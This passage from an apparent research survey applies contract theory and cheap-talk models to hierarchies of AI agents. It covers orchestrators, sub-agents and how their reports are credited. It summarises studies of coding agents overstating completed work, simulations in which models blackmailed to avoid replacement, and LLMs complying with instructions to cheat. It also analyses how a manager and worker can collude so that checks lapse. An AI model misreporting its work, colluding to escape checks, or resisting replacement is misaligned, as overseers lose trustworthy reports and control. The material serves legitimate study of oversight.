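where B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is how much unmeasured work each unit of measured work displaces. If B₁ is 3, B₂ is 4 and d is one half, the best bonus is 1. If d is 1, it is −1, so the designer should discourage the measured work although it is valuable in itself. When doing one kind of work makes the other easier, d is negative and the bonus should be larger than B₁.

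This also helps explain why attainment pay leads to easy goals. The designer can measure whether a worker reached its goal much more easily than whether the goal was worth setting. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) cites similar work by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who treat the reward used to train an AI system as an incomplete contract and attribute reward hacking to what the contract leaves out.

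A fixed wage is harder to use in machine learning. The builder does useful work without a bonus, but an untrained network that always receives the same reward has nothing to learn from. A fixed wage makes more sense for a language model that already follows instructions, since leaving out a misleading bonus might preserve what the model does well.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weaker ones. Training a separate forecaster would follow the same logic, since the designer could grade its forecasts strictly without influencing which goals the manager sets.

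### Contracts for language-model agents

In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) apply these ideas to users who delegate tasks to language models they can't observe. Providers commonly charge by the token, which rewards long answers, so the paper considers paying for results instead. An agent chooses between a cheap model and a more capable, expensive one, and decides how many tokens to use. The user sees only the quality of the answers and pays the agent a share α of their value.

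They assume that accuracy rises with the number of tokens x but levels off:

accuracy = M(1 − e^(−kx))

M is the model's highest possible accuracy, and k determines how quickly it gets there. For some models, the formula also includes a number of tokens that the model must use before it gets anything right. A larger share leads the agent to use more tokens. If the expensive model is worth using at all, the agent may also switch to it once the share reaches a threshold.

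They fitted the formula to real models and had a simple learning program choose the model and token budget. On mathematics problems with two sizes of Llama 3.2, the theory predicted that the program would switch models at a share of 0.37, and it switched at 0.41. The predicted share was 0.73 for the DeepSeek pair and 0.26 for the Gemma pair, and the program switched at 0.82 and 0.29, respectively. By their formulas, a user of the Llama pair does best by offering just enough to cause the switch. The user then keeps value equal to about 45 points of accuracy, compared with 37 under the best contract for the small model.

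The test supports the theory for a program built to maximise this payoff. When Sreenivas and Larson asked a much stronger language model to make the choices, it mostly picked the right model but not the right token budget. They also assume that checking answers is free.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. The user gets a rough signal of quality for free and can pay for a closer inspection. In one of the paper's examples, good work is worth 2 to the user and costs the provider 1, the free signal reveals nothing, and an inspection costs 1. To get good work, the user has to pay the provider 1 and the inspector 1, which leaves the user with no gain.

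Random inspections can reduce the user's inspection costs, but they leave no best contract. The user could inspect one job in a hundred and pay 100 for each one that passes. The provider would still expect 1 for good work, but inspections would cost the user only 0.01 per job. Inspecting one job in a thousand and paying 1,000 for each pass would cost even less, and the user could keep saving by inspecting less often and paying more. Saig and colleagues restore a best contract either by stopping the user from committing to an inspection rate or by requiring that an inspection never raise the payment above what the provider would have received without it.

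Contracts like these assume that an AI agent tries to maximise its payment minus its costs. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) defends this as a useful model, but admits that it partly conflates agents with the companies that provide them. A company that pays for computation has a reason to save tokens, but the model it runs may not, unless training gave it one. According to *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. An agent may understand a contract and still not maximise its own payoff. In a game that Malenfant (2026) describes in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Anthropic's Fable 5 ranked the payoffs correctly every time, yet helped another agent in 97.9% of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff.

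## Goal messages to workers with interests of their own

In Ahilan and Dayan's game, a worker goes to the blue landmark because the message "blue" changes what it earns. A worker with interests of its own needs some other reason to act on a message, and that changes what the manager can gain by lying. A message can influence a worker in at least three ways:

- A command sets the worker's pay. "Go to blue" makes blue worth 1 to the worker and everything else worth 0.
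- A promise adds pay to what the worker already wants. "You get 2 for reaching blue" works if the worker expects the manager to pay, and if 2 outweighs what the worker could get elsewhere.
- Cheap talk changes nobody's payoff. "Blue is your best choice" works only if the worker has grounds to think that the manager knows more and isn't misleading it.

A manager can hardly lie to a worker about the reward attached to a command, because sending the command creates that reward. But it can later break a promise, and it can lie through cheap talk (messages that don't directly affect rewards).

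### How much cheap talk can convey

Suppose a task needs an amount of effort m between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. The manager knows m and the worker doesn't. The worker chooses its effort y, and their losses are

manager: (y − m)²

worker: (y − m + d)²

The worker would therefore like to do d less than the task needs. Let d be 1/20.

The manager can't simply report m. Suppose m is 0.50. If the worker took reports literally, it would respond to "0.50" with an effort of 0.45, so the manager would do better to report "0.55". A worker that expected this exaggeration would subtract more, the manager would then add more, and the reports could no longer be taken literally.

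Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information survives. At equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the range into intervals and reveals only which one m lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself is correct.) Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the intervals for quadratic losses like these. If the worker learns only that m lies between m_{i−1} and m_i, its best effort is the midpoint less d:

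y_i = (m_{i−1} + m_i)/2 − d

When m falls exactly on a boundary, the manager must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so each boundary lies halfway between the efforts on either side of it. Substituting the efforts gives

m_{i+1} − m_i = (m_i − m_{i−1}) + 4d

Each interval is therefore 4d longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the first has length L, their lengths add up to N·L + 2N(N − 1)d, which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

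2N(N − 1)d < 1

With d = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the manager can send at most three distinct messages:

| Message | Effort the task needs | Effort the worker makes |
|---|---|---|
| "Light" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.02 |
| "Medium" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.25 |
| "Heavy" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.68 |

Exaggerating no longer helps the manager, because the steps between messages are too large. If the task needs 0.4, the worker puts in 0.15 too little effort after "medium" but would put in 0.28 too much after "heavy". The manager can be fairly exact about light jobs, while "heavy" covers more than half the range. None of the three messages is a lie, since "heavy" has come to mean "more than 0.47" and the manager sends it only when the task needs more than that.

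A smaller conflict allows finer messages. If d is 0.01, seven are possible, and if d is 1/4 or more, only one is, which means that the manager can tell the worker nothing. Babbling also remains an equilibrium for any d. Under some further assumptions, Sobel and Crawford show that both sides would choose the equilibrium with the most intervals if they had to choose before the sender learned m. (Whether learning agents get there is a question for a later section.)

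This manager is on outcome pay. It still can't be exact, because the worker doesn't pursue whatever the message names, which was one of the premises of the argument for outcome pay. The difference of interest costs it more than the 1/20 of effort that the worker holds back. Its average loss is the variance of m within the intervals plus d²:

0.0159 + 0.0025 = 0.0184

Most of that comes from vagueness.

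### Committing to a disclosure rule

If the manager could commit in advance to reporting m exactly, the worker would always choose m − 0.05, and the manager's loss would fall to 0.0025, about a seventh of what it was. The worker would gain too, since it could always choose the effort it likes best. In this example any vaguer rule would increase the manager's loss, so a manager that can commit chooses complete honesty.

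Commitment doesn't always lead to full disclosure. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no further information the judge acquits everyone, and with full information she convicts 30%. The prosecutor can do better by choosing an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is therefore as likely to be guilty as not, which is just enough for the judge to convict if she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, as the paper assumes. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

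The prosecutor never makes a false statement. He decides how much the investigation can reveal, but he can't distort or conceal the result. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical work on direct communication assumes either that a sender can withhold verifiable information but can't lie, or that it can lie at no direct cost. Persuasion is closer to the first assumption than it seems, since Kamenica (2019) reports that full commitment leads to the same outcomes as a model in which the sender publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides which verifiable facts to pass on.

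In the effort example, a manager that can withhold m but not lie about it ends up revealing it. Suppose the manager can either prove what m is or stay silent. A worker that gets no proof responds to the average m across the cases in which the manager stays silent. Whenever the task needs more effort than this average, the manager gains by showing its proof. The manager then stays silent only about easier tasks, so the average falls, and this repeats until the worker takes silence to mean that the task needs almost no effort. The argument requires the worker to know that the manager had proof to show. Otherwise, the worker can't conclude anything from silence, and withholding works much as a lie would.

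Commitment can also be partial. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank sometimes issues its official report and sometimes whatever message the country's leader prefers, and the firm that reads it can't tell which. Auditing only some of a manager's messages would create a similar situation.

### Persuasion between learning agents

In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play a game of this kind. A professor writes letters to a company about students, a third of whom are strong and the rest weak. The company gets a reward of 1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for hiring a weak one and 0 for hiring nobody, while the professor gets 1 for every hire. If the letters carry no information, the company hires nobody and both get 0. If the letters are honest, both average 1/3 per student. The professor does best by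 recommending every strong student and slightly fewer than half of the weak ones, which gives the professor an average of nearly 2/3 per student and the company barely more than 0.

The limit of one half comes from the obedience constraint, the condition under which a receiver gains by following a recommendation. For every recommended action a and every alternative a′,

Σ over states s of P(s) · φ(a|s) · [ w(s, a) − w(s, a′) ] ≥ 0

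P(s) is the probability of the state, φ(a|s) is how often the sender recommends action a in that state, and w is the receiver's payoff. If the professor recommends a share x of the weak students, following the advice to hire is worth 1/3 − (2/3)x to the company, which is negative when x is more than one half.

Training the professor and company with an ordinary policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy directly towards higher return, produced letters that carried no information. When Lin and colleagues added a penalty for violating a version of the obedience constraint, the professor learned the partly honest rule that was best for it. A third method, DIAL, which comes from work on cooperative teams, produced honest letters. It trains the sender on the receiver's reward instead of the sender's own, so in effect it rewards the professor for good hiring decisions.

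The professor used 1 to signal a strong student in some runs and 0 in others, and the company learned to interpret either code. Lin and colleagues therefore measure honesty as the absolute difference between how often the professor sends 1 for strong students and how often it does so for weak ones. The honest rule scores 1, the professor's favourite rule scores about 0.5, and uninformative letters score 0. Honesty rose when they required that following the advice leave the company better off by some margin, or when they increased the penalty, until the letters were already very honest.

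Another test used a small grid where the receiver is rewarded for reaching a green apple and the sender is rewarded only when the receiver reaches a red one. The sender sees both apples. The penalty alone was not enough in this test, and the sender also had to learn from how its messages changed the receiver's action probabilities. The sender earned less reward when the receiver could see more for itself.

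These results are limited evidence about selfish managers because the designer imposed the obedience constraint. Computing it required estimates of the receiver's payoffs and access to its policy during training. Without the constraint, the self-interested professor failed to establish any trust. The receivers also learned in a simple way. Lin and colleagues point out that a far-sighted company could refuse to hire anyone until the letters became more honest, but they leave such receivers to future work.

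Lin and colleagues drop the assumption that the sender announces its rule and keeps to it, so the receiver has to learn the rule from experience. After training, a designer can commit the manager to its rule by freezing its network. The manager then can't change the rule to suit a particular case, and workers that interact with it often enough can learn how far to trust it. They lose that assurance if the manager keeps learning.

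### Letting the worker decide

Sometimes the worker has information the manager lacks. The manager can ask for that information and then set a goal, or let the worker choose its own goal. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that delegating is better for the manager unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the manager's uncertainty.

The effort example makes the reason visible. Let the worker know m and prefer an effort of m − d, as before. If it decides for itself, the manager loses d². If it instead sends one of N messages and the manager picks the effort, the manager loses

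1/(12N²) + d²(N² − 1)/3

With two or more messages, the second term alone is at least d², the manager's loss under delegation, so delegation is always better than communication. When d = 1/20, the manager loses 0.0025 by delegating and 0.0159 with the best communication, because a biased worker distorts what it tells the manager by far more than it would distort the decision. Once d reaches 1/4, no useful message is possible, and the loss from communication stays at 1/12. Delegation still gives a smaller loss until d is about 0.29, above which the manager does better to ignore the worker and decide alone.

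Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the worker's choice typically hurts the manager unless the conflict is extreme, and that handing control to an intermediary is sometimes best. But the case for delegation depends on the type of decision. In *Accept or Reject*, the manager can only approve or refuse a project, and if it has no information of its own, cheap talk leads to the same outcome as delegation.

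Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested the choice on people in a laboratory. A manager needs one of three projects done, and only the worker knows which of four states holds. Each cell gives the manager's payoff and then the worker's:

| State | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
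| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 4 | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

The manager and worker agree on the best project in the first three states, which are equally likely, and disagree in the fourth. The manager can keep the decision and listen to a message from the worker, or it can delegate the decision and rule out some projects. A delegating manager that forbids C loses 90 in state 3 and gains 70 in state 4, because the worker chooses B instead in both states. In theory, the manager should therefore allow all three projects if the chance of agreement is above 70%, only A and B if it is between about 52% and 70%, and only A if it is lower.

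Managers who delegated restricted workers more when their interests were less aligned. But the choice between delegating and listening showed no significant trend with alignment, and managers often kept the decision themselves. Listening worked better than the simplest equilibrium predictions suggested, because workers almost always told the truth in the three states where they agreed with the manager and distorted it mainly in the fourth. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest share of trusting managers may be enough to keep messages informative, since their trust gives even strategic workers a reason to send informative ones.

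In the effort example, the worker always wants to do a little less, so every message is suspect. In the experiment, interests conflict in only one state, and a manager can forbid the project that would hurt it most in that state. A designer who can predict where a sub-agent's interests diverge could likewise let the sub-agent choose most actions and forbid only a few.

### Contracts for workers with hidden skills

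In *M3RL*, Shu and Tian (2018) trained a manager that can't see its workers' skills or preferences. The manager offers each worker a contract that promises a bonus for reaching a goal. If the worker reaches the goal, the manager gets the goal's value minus the bonus. If the worker fails, the manager pays nothing but has lost the time.

Each worker pursues the goal for which its own preference plus any bonus is highest, even if it can't reach that goal. A worker may therefore accept a contract it can't fulfil, so its acceptance carries no information about its skill. Shu and Tian call this deceptive, but it doesn't meet the behavioural definition of deception, because the worker doesn't accept in order to influence the manager.

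The manager has to learn about skill from results. It keeps a running estimate of the chance that each worker will reach each goal, for each bonus and length of time, and updates it after every contract:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × z

where z is 1 if the worker reached the goal and 0 if it didn't. A neural network combines this record with the worker's recent behaviour and learns partly by predicting the worker's next action. Occasionally the manager also gives a worker a random goal and leaves it in place for a whole episode, so that a failure is evidence about the worker's ability and can't be due to a change of orders.

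In the first of two test environments, four workers collect resources of four types. Each worker values its favourite type at 1 and the others at 0. The manager gets 3 for each item collected under contract and can offer the worker a bonus of 1 or 2. To get a worker to collect a type other than its favourite, the manager must offer 2, because a bonus of 1 only equals the value of the favourite. Offering 2 for a worker's favourite type halves the manager's gain from 2 to 1, so the manager gains more when it guesses preferences correctly.

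In the second environment, eight workers gather materials and craft items in stages. The manager earns 10 for each final item and nothing for the earlier steps, but it has to pay for those steps too. An inexperienced manager might stop hiring before it discovered what hiring could earn, so Shu and Tian at first left the payments out of its training reward, which they describe as a loan.

Over five runs, the manager eventually earned about as much reward as one told every worker's true skills and preferences. A version that identified workers from their recent movements learned extremely slowly in the first environment and learned nothing in the second. When Shu and Tian replaced three quarters of the team every 2,000 episodes, their manager adapted quickly, while one that explored by changing goals at random moments never caught up. Most of the workers followed fixed rules. With workers trained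 by reinforcement learning, the manager took longer but reached a comparable reward.

The experiment doesn't test whether the manager would keep its promises, because the program pays every bonus automatically. The workers don't bargain either. A worker that looked ahead could refuse a bonus of 1 for its favourite job until the manager offered 2, much as Soviet enterprises held back output to keep their targets low.

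Lin and colleagues describe later work that extended the idea of influencing agents through rewards, including LIO (2020), in which agents learn to reward one another directly, and the AI Economist (2022), which learns tax policies. They point out that such rewards affect the recipient only through its learning, while a message can change its next action. An M3RL contract can do both, because the worker reads the offer before it acts and collects the bonus afterwards. M3RL lacks the guarantees of Ivanov and colleagues' later contracts, but its manager only needs to observe what its workers do and doesn't need access to their value estimates.

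## Reports of progress back up the hierarchy

The contracts in M3RL work because a program detects when a worker has reached its goal and pays the bonus automatically. Many hierarchies have no such program. For example, an orchestrator that asks a sub-agent to find out why a payment page fails gets back a few paragraphs of text and has to decide from them whether the sub-agent succeeded.

How far a manager can trust a report of progress depends on where it comes from. A measurement, such as whether an agent has crossed a border in a maze, is hard to fake, but it exists only for goals with an exact test. A worker can report on any goal, but it may gain from a favourable report. A judge (a person or another model) can assess goals without an exact test, but only from the evidence it receives. If it reads only the worker's report, it mostly grades how convincing the report is. Real systems mix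 these sources. For example, when a coding agent reports that all tests pass, the result is a measurement, but the agent may have written the tests.

### When a false report pays the manager

Suppose a manager receives a reward of 1 for each success at goal A, which its worker reaches 30% of the time. If a measurement determines success, the manager averages 0.3 per order. If the worker's report determines success and the worker always claims it, the manager receives 1 per order. Exposing the false claims would lower the manager's average reward by 0.7, so it has an incentive not to. Under reward hiding, the worker is also rewarded for reaching the goal, so both gain from the same false report.

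A manager rewarded for the actual outcome benefits from truthful reports by its workers. An attempt at A succeeds 30% of the time and a success is worth 10, so an attempt is worth 3 on average. When the first attempt fails, a truthful report lets the manager order a second, so truthful reports are worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 per job. But if the designer judges the outcome from the manager's own summary, the manager gains by passing a false report of success further up.

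Economists study this problem as collusion. In the standard model, which Jean Tirole published in 1986, a principal relies on a supervisor for information about an agent's work. In a hierarchy of learning agents, the principal is the designer, the supervisor is the manager and the agent is the worker. Tirole's earlier working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), argued that coalitions within an organisation can considerably reduce both supervision and communication. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes deals in which the supervisor and agent agree to misrepresent what an inspection found from deals in which the agent pays the supervisor beforehand to stop monitoring.

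A manager and worker that both earn reward from the same report can collude without an agreement, and unlike people who collude, they don't have to split the gain. A manager that happens not to check its workers earns more than one that does, so training teaches it not to check.

### What it takes to deter a false report

The designer can discourage false reports with spot checks. Suppose a false report of success gains 1 if nobody checks it and costs P if somebody does. If the chance of a check is q, the expected gain from lying is

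(1 − q) · 1 − q · P

This is negative when P is greater than (1 − q)/q. The penalty has to exceed 9 if the chance of a check is 10%, and 99 if the chance is 1%.

A penalty of this size deters only a worker that knows it has failed. Suppose the worker thinks it has a 50% chance of having succeeded, and a claim of success earns 1 unless a check exposes it as false. If the chance of a check is 10%, the claim has a 5% chance of being exposed. With a penalty of 10, the worker expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 from claiming success and 0 from reporting failure. The penalty would have to exceed 19 to deter the worker from claiming success.

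Deterring a false report takes larger penalties when the manager and worker collude. If each gains 1 from the false report and they can share the penalties when exposed, those penalties have to add up to more than 18. If the manager carries out the checks, it can stop making them, and then no penalty works. So the designer needs some checks that don't depend on the manager.

### Do sub-agents have goals of their own?

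Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that designers should analyse hierarchies of language models this way. They take two categories from economics. Hidden information is what an agent knows about itself before anyone delegates to it, as the seller of a used car knows whether the car is any good. Hidden action is what the agent does afterwards that the principal can't see, as when an employee shirks.

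They identify three sources of private information in language-model agents:

- **Context:** A sub-agent works from its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The orchestrator doesn't automatically see what is in it.
- **Weights:** The numbers inside the model determine its behaviour, but it is very hard to work out from them what the model is doing.
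- **Reasoning:** The orchestrator usually doesn't see the sub-agent's reasoning, and an explanation written afterwards may not match it.

An orchestrator could demand every intermediate step, but it would then have to read them all, and its context window is also limited. Rauba and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection that better technology will make sub-agents transparent. They argue that if monitoring took no resources, there would be little reason to delegate.

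Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that private information does no harm if sub-agents report it truthfully. Their argument therefore also depends on sub-agents having goals that conflict with the orchestrator's. They support this mainly with tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that the model's overseers don't share. In some simulations, models used blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

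These tests are weak evidence about ordinary sub-agents. They mostly put a model in conflict with people, and the blackmail cases involved a threat to the model or a clash of goals. A sub-agent that searches a code base for an orchestrator usually faces neither. Rauba and colleagues describe a language model supervising other models as a forward-looking case. They also assume that agents maximise their own payoffs, because developers train them to optimise an objective, but the model in Malenfant's game usually didn't maximise its own payoff.

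The framework does not need to assume that sub-agents have secret goals. If training rewarded reports that looked successful, a sub-agent may have learned to write such reports whatever its other goals.

### How often agents overstate their work

*MCAIR* (2026) defines misreporting without regard to the agent's beliefs or intentions. It compares whether the agent completed the task with whether the agent claimed to have done so in its final report. The report is unfaithful if the agent claims success that the work doesn't support, while an honest report of failure counts as faithful. The definition therefore covers honest mistakes as well as lies.

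*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts unfaithful claims by type, and 235 of them (69.3%) overstate what the work achieved. The largest group, with 110 claims, concerns requirements that the agent hadn't finished. In another 71, the agent promises behaviour under a condition that the code doesn't handle, and in 56 it treats an intermediate result as proof that the software works.

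In one case, an agent had to give a database the same indexes whether its tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped the indexes for tables whose keys already had a certain form. The agent may well have believed its report. The 69.3% is a share of unfaithful claims, so it doesn't show how often agents misreport.

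*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often left requested work undone and commonly gave a misleading account of it. The paper offers possible explanations based on training. If a grader can't tell whether work is finished or only looks finished, it may score a model lower for admitting gaps than for claiming to be done, so training would penalise candour. Or the training tasks may have taken so little effort that models always did the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished finishing the work from claiming to have finished it, and the difference would appear only when work took more effort.

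These findings concern agents in general and don't show how often sub-agents mislead their orchestrators. Measuring how often orchestrators knowingly pass on false summaries is even harder, because an orchestrator that repeats a false claim may believe it. A study would have to compare the sub-agent's report with the work and establish what the orchestrator had seen before writing its own report.

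### Error and poor coordination

Many failures in hierarchies of coding agents have simpler causes than misreporting. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks, with and without sub-agents. They examined all 1,062 runs in which the main agent could create sub-agents and found 804 coordination failures.

In the most common pattern (154 instances), the main agent launched so much parallel work that it exhausted the time or resources needed for the rest of the job. In another 128, sub-agents stopped before finishing, and in 120, agents overwrote files that were part of the finished product. In only 18 instances (2.2%), the main agent declared the whole task complete without fully checking the combined result.

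Even those 18 aren't necessarily lies. In one, a main agent combined four sub-agents' modules and checked the program's normal output but not its error output. It knew the program handled some errors in a simplified way and declared the task complete anyway. This is close to misreporting but could also be carelessness.

A sub-agent can also be wrong without having made a mistake. In one run, two sub-agents used the same temporary folder for their test files. One replaced the other's files, and the other kept working with the wrong files without detecting the change.

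Work can go unreported too. In another run, Kimi Code's main agent divided a program for processing biological sequences among 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them to finish. It assumed they had two hours, but the whole task had a 40-minute limit. Two sub-agents reported completion before the time limit cut off the other 18. Five of those 18 had already written their files, so a manager that counted only reports would have underestimated the progress.

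Comparing reports with results is not enough to tell an honest error from a misreport. An auditor also has to look at what the agent had seen when it wrote the report. A sub-agent whose file was intact when it reported had no evidence of failure, even if another agent overwrote the file later. A sub-agent that had skipped half the requirements already had evidence of failure when it reported.

### Crediting each sub-agent's report

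Rewarding sub-agents for the team's final answer can reinforce bad reports. A sub-agent that sends a misleading report gets credit if the main agent finds the right answer anyway, and one that sends a useful report gets blamed if the main agent ignores it. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct both errors in a system that researches difficult questions on the web.

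The same language model acts as the main agent and the sub-agents, with different instructions for each role, and training updates it in both roles together. Moonshot, by contrast, kept Kimi K2.5's sub-agents frozen. The system attempts each question four times, and the only team reward is for a correct final answer. Each attempt's advantage follows the standard GRPO formula.

A separate model then judges each sub-agent's report as helpful, harmful or neutral. The judge receives the question, the correct answer, the subtask, the report and excerpts from what the sub-agent's tools returned, but not the main agent's answer. A helpful report contains accurate, supported information that advances the research, such as evidence that rules out a plausible wrong answer. A harmful report makes a confident claim that is seriously misleading. All other reports are neutral, including a candid report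 that a search found nothing and a correct guess without evidence. A report also counts as neutral if the judge isn't confident.

The label determines how much of the team's advantage A the sub-agent inherits:

Helpful: max(A, 0)

Neutral: A

Harmful: min(A, 0)

Suppose one attempt in four is correct, with an advantage of 1.73, while each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58. Suppose too that a sub-agent's report doesn't affect which attempts succeed. If the sub-agent shared the team's advantage, it would average zero however it reported. With the filter (leaving out some further weighting), it averages +0.43 for helpful reports, zero for neutral ones and −0.43 for harmful ones. The sub-agent therefore gains from reporting accurately even when its report doesn't affect the answer.

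The filter doesn't fully protect honest reporting. When an attempt fails, a sub-agent that admits it found nothing gets −0.58, the same as one that confidently makes a false claim. The honest sub-agent gets more than the other only when the team succeeds.

Wu and colleagues compared four versions of the system on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. All the versions trained by reinforcement learning started from the same model. The last column shows the number of critical steps, Moonshot's measure of length.

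| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Main agent only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Both roles, shared credit | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Both roles, filtered credit | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Training with shared credit made the reports worse, while training with the filter improved them. The gain in accuracy is less convincing because the filtered version is only one point better than the starting model, and the comparison doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The reduction in critical steps is much larger. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports reduce the need for corrective searches, but didn't measure this directly.

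The same judge labelled reports during training and produced the percentages in the table, so part of the improvement may come from reports that suit this particular judge. The method also requires a known correct answer for every training question, which many real jobs don't have.

Even in the best version, the judge labelled about one report in ten harmful. These reports had already passed a check by a verifier, which was the same model in another role and may miss the same errors as the sub-agent. The percentages count misleading claims about the question in sub-agents' reports to a main agent, not false claims to have finished.

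### Broad goals and dishonest reports

A manager may be able to get a false report without explicitly asking for one. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with people who gave instructions to machines. In their first experiment, 597 participants either reported ten private die rolls themselves or had a machine report them. Each report paid one cent per point, so reporting a six paid six cents whatever the die showed.

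Participants who delegated either specified exactly what the machine should report for each roll, chose example data for it to learn from, or set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who specified rules, 50% of those who chose example data and only 15% of those who set the dial. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who did.

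Köbis and colleagues explain that a broad goal lets people profit from cheating without having to spell it out. Their main findings also held when they analysed the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest groups. This check matters because the dial had seven settings, which gave people more ways to be slightly dishonest.

Written instructions produced less dishonesty than the dial. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for human and machine agents, and by their own account about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. There was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

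The agents' responses differed much more. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79%. Human agents were much more likely to refuse, even though they earned more by complying. The most effective remedy was adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the instructions. These are older models, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

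The explanation for the dial result depends on people's discomfort with asking for a lie. An orchestrator may not feel that discomfort, so the experiments don't show that it would choose vague goals for the same reason. It could still learn to choose them if it were rewarded for reported success and vague goals led to more favourable reports.

### Feedback on parts of a task

A supervisor who inspects the work itself doesn't have to trust reports, but a long job may be more than one person can assess. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning as one approach to this. *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) proves when feedback on parts of the job is enough.

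The agents' supervisor can assess only short stretches of work. For example, if a job has 10 subtasks of 20 steps each, the supervisor can assess the 20 steps of one subtask or the sequence of 10 goals, but not all 200 steps. Similarly, a reader might be able to rate an essay's outline and each of its arguments, but not the whole essay in detail.

If the supervisor gives numerical ratings, feedback on the subtasks is sufficient. With enough training, the average performance of the manager and workers approaches the best possible with the available goals. Losses from imperfect subtasks add up instead of multiplying.

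The proof relies on a large bonus for workers that finish exactly at their goal. The bonus must be at least twice the highest possible score for the whole job, which is 400 in this example if each step scores at most 1. Without it, a worker could score well on its own subtask and leave the next worker in a hopeless position.

Comparisons provide less information. A supervisor who says only which of two attempts at a subtask is better can rank attempts at goal A and attempts at goal B, but can't establish whether A is worth more than B. Yan and Lipton show that in some tasks, no amount of this feedback removes the resulting loss, so the supervisor must also compare whole plans.

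When comparing plans, the supervisor can consider how the current workers would carry them out or assume that every worker performs perfectly. Assuming perfect workers is easier, but it biases the comparison. Under that assumption, the contribution of N subtask comparisons to the error bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4), instead of N^(−1/2) with an accurate view of the current workers. Halving that contribution therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

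These results assume that somebody has supplied the goals and that some policy can reach each of them with certainty. As Yan and Lipton point out, the learned system can only be as good as those goals. The results also assume that the supervisor rates the work itself. If it rated the workers' summaries instead, a worker could improve its rating by writing a better summary, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

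## When learned agents depart from the incentive argument

A manager may not learn to be honest even when the payment rule makes honesty its best policy. Training may fail to find that policy. For example, a manager on outcome pay may keep ordering goal B even though goal A would earn it more. Training may also produce a manager that pursues something other than its pay, because pursuing either one led to the same choices in every situation it met during training.

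A designer can often tell these failures apart by testing the manager again under training conditions. A manager that hasn't found its best policy earns less reward than it could even there, while one that pursues a different goal may earn as much as possible and fail only when conditions change.

### Hard goals and inexperienced workers

A hard goal looks worse than it is while the worker is still learning to reach it. Ahilan and Dayan pretrained their workers because a manager might otherwise discard such goals. Suppose a manager can order goal A or goal B, and the worker starts by reaching A 10% of the time and gains one percentage point for every 100 attempts. A becomes the better order once that rate passes 18%, which takes 800 attempts. If the manager already prefers B and tries A only in the 5% of orders it uses for exploration, those attempts take 16,000 orders. If it stops exploring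 before then, it will keep ordering B.

The manager's low value estimate for goal A may be correct for its current worker. The argument for rewarding the manager for outcomes assumes that training finds the manager's best policy. It fails here because the goals the manager assigns determine which skills the worker learns. A designer can check for this by training a copy of the worker on A, then comparing the value of assigning it A with that of assigning it B.

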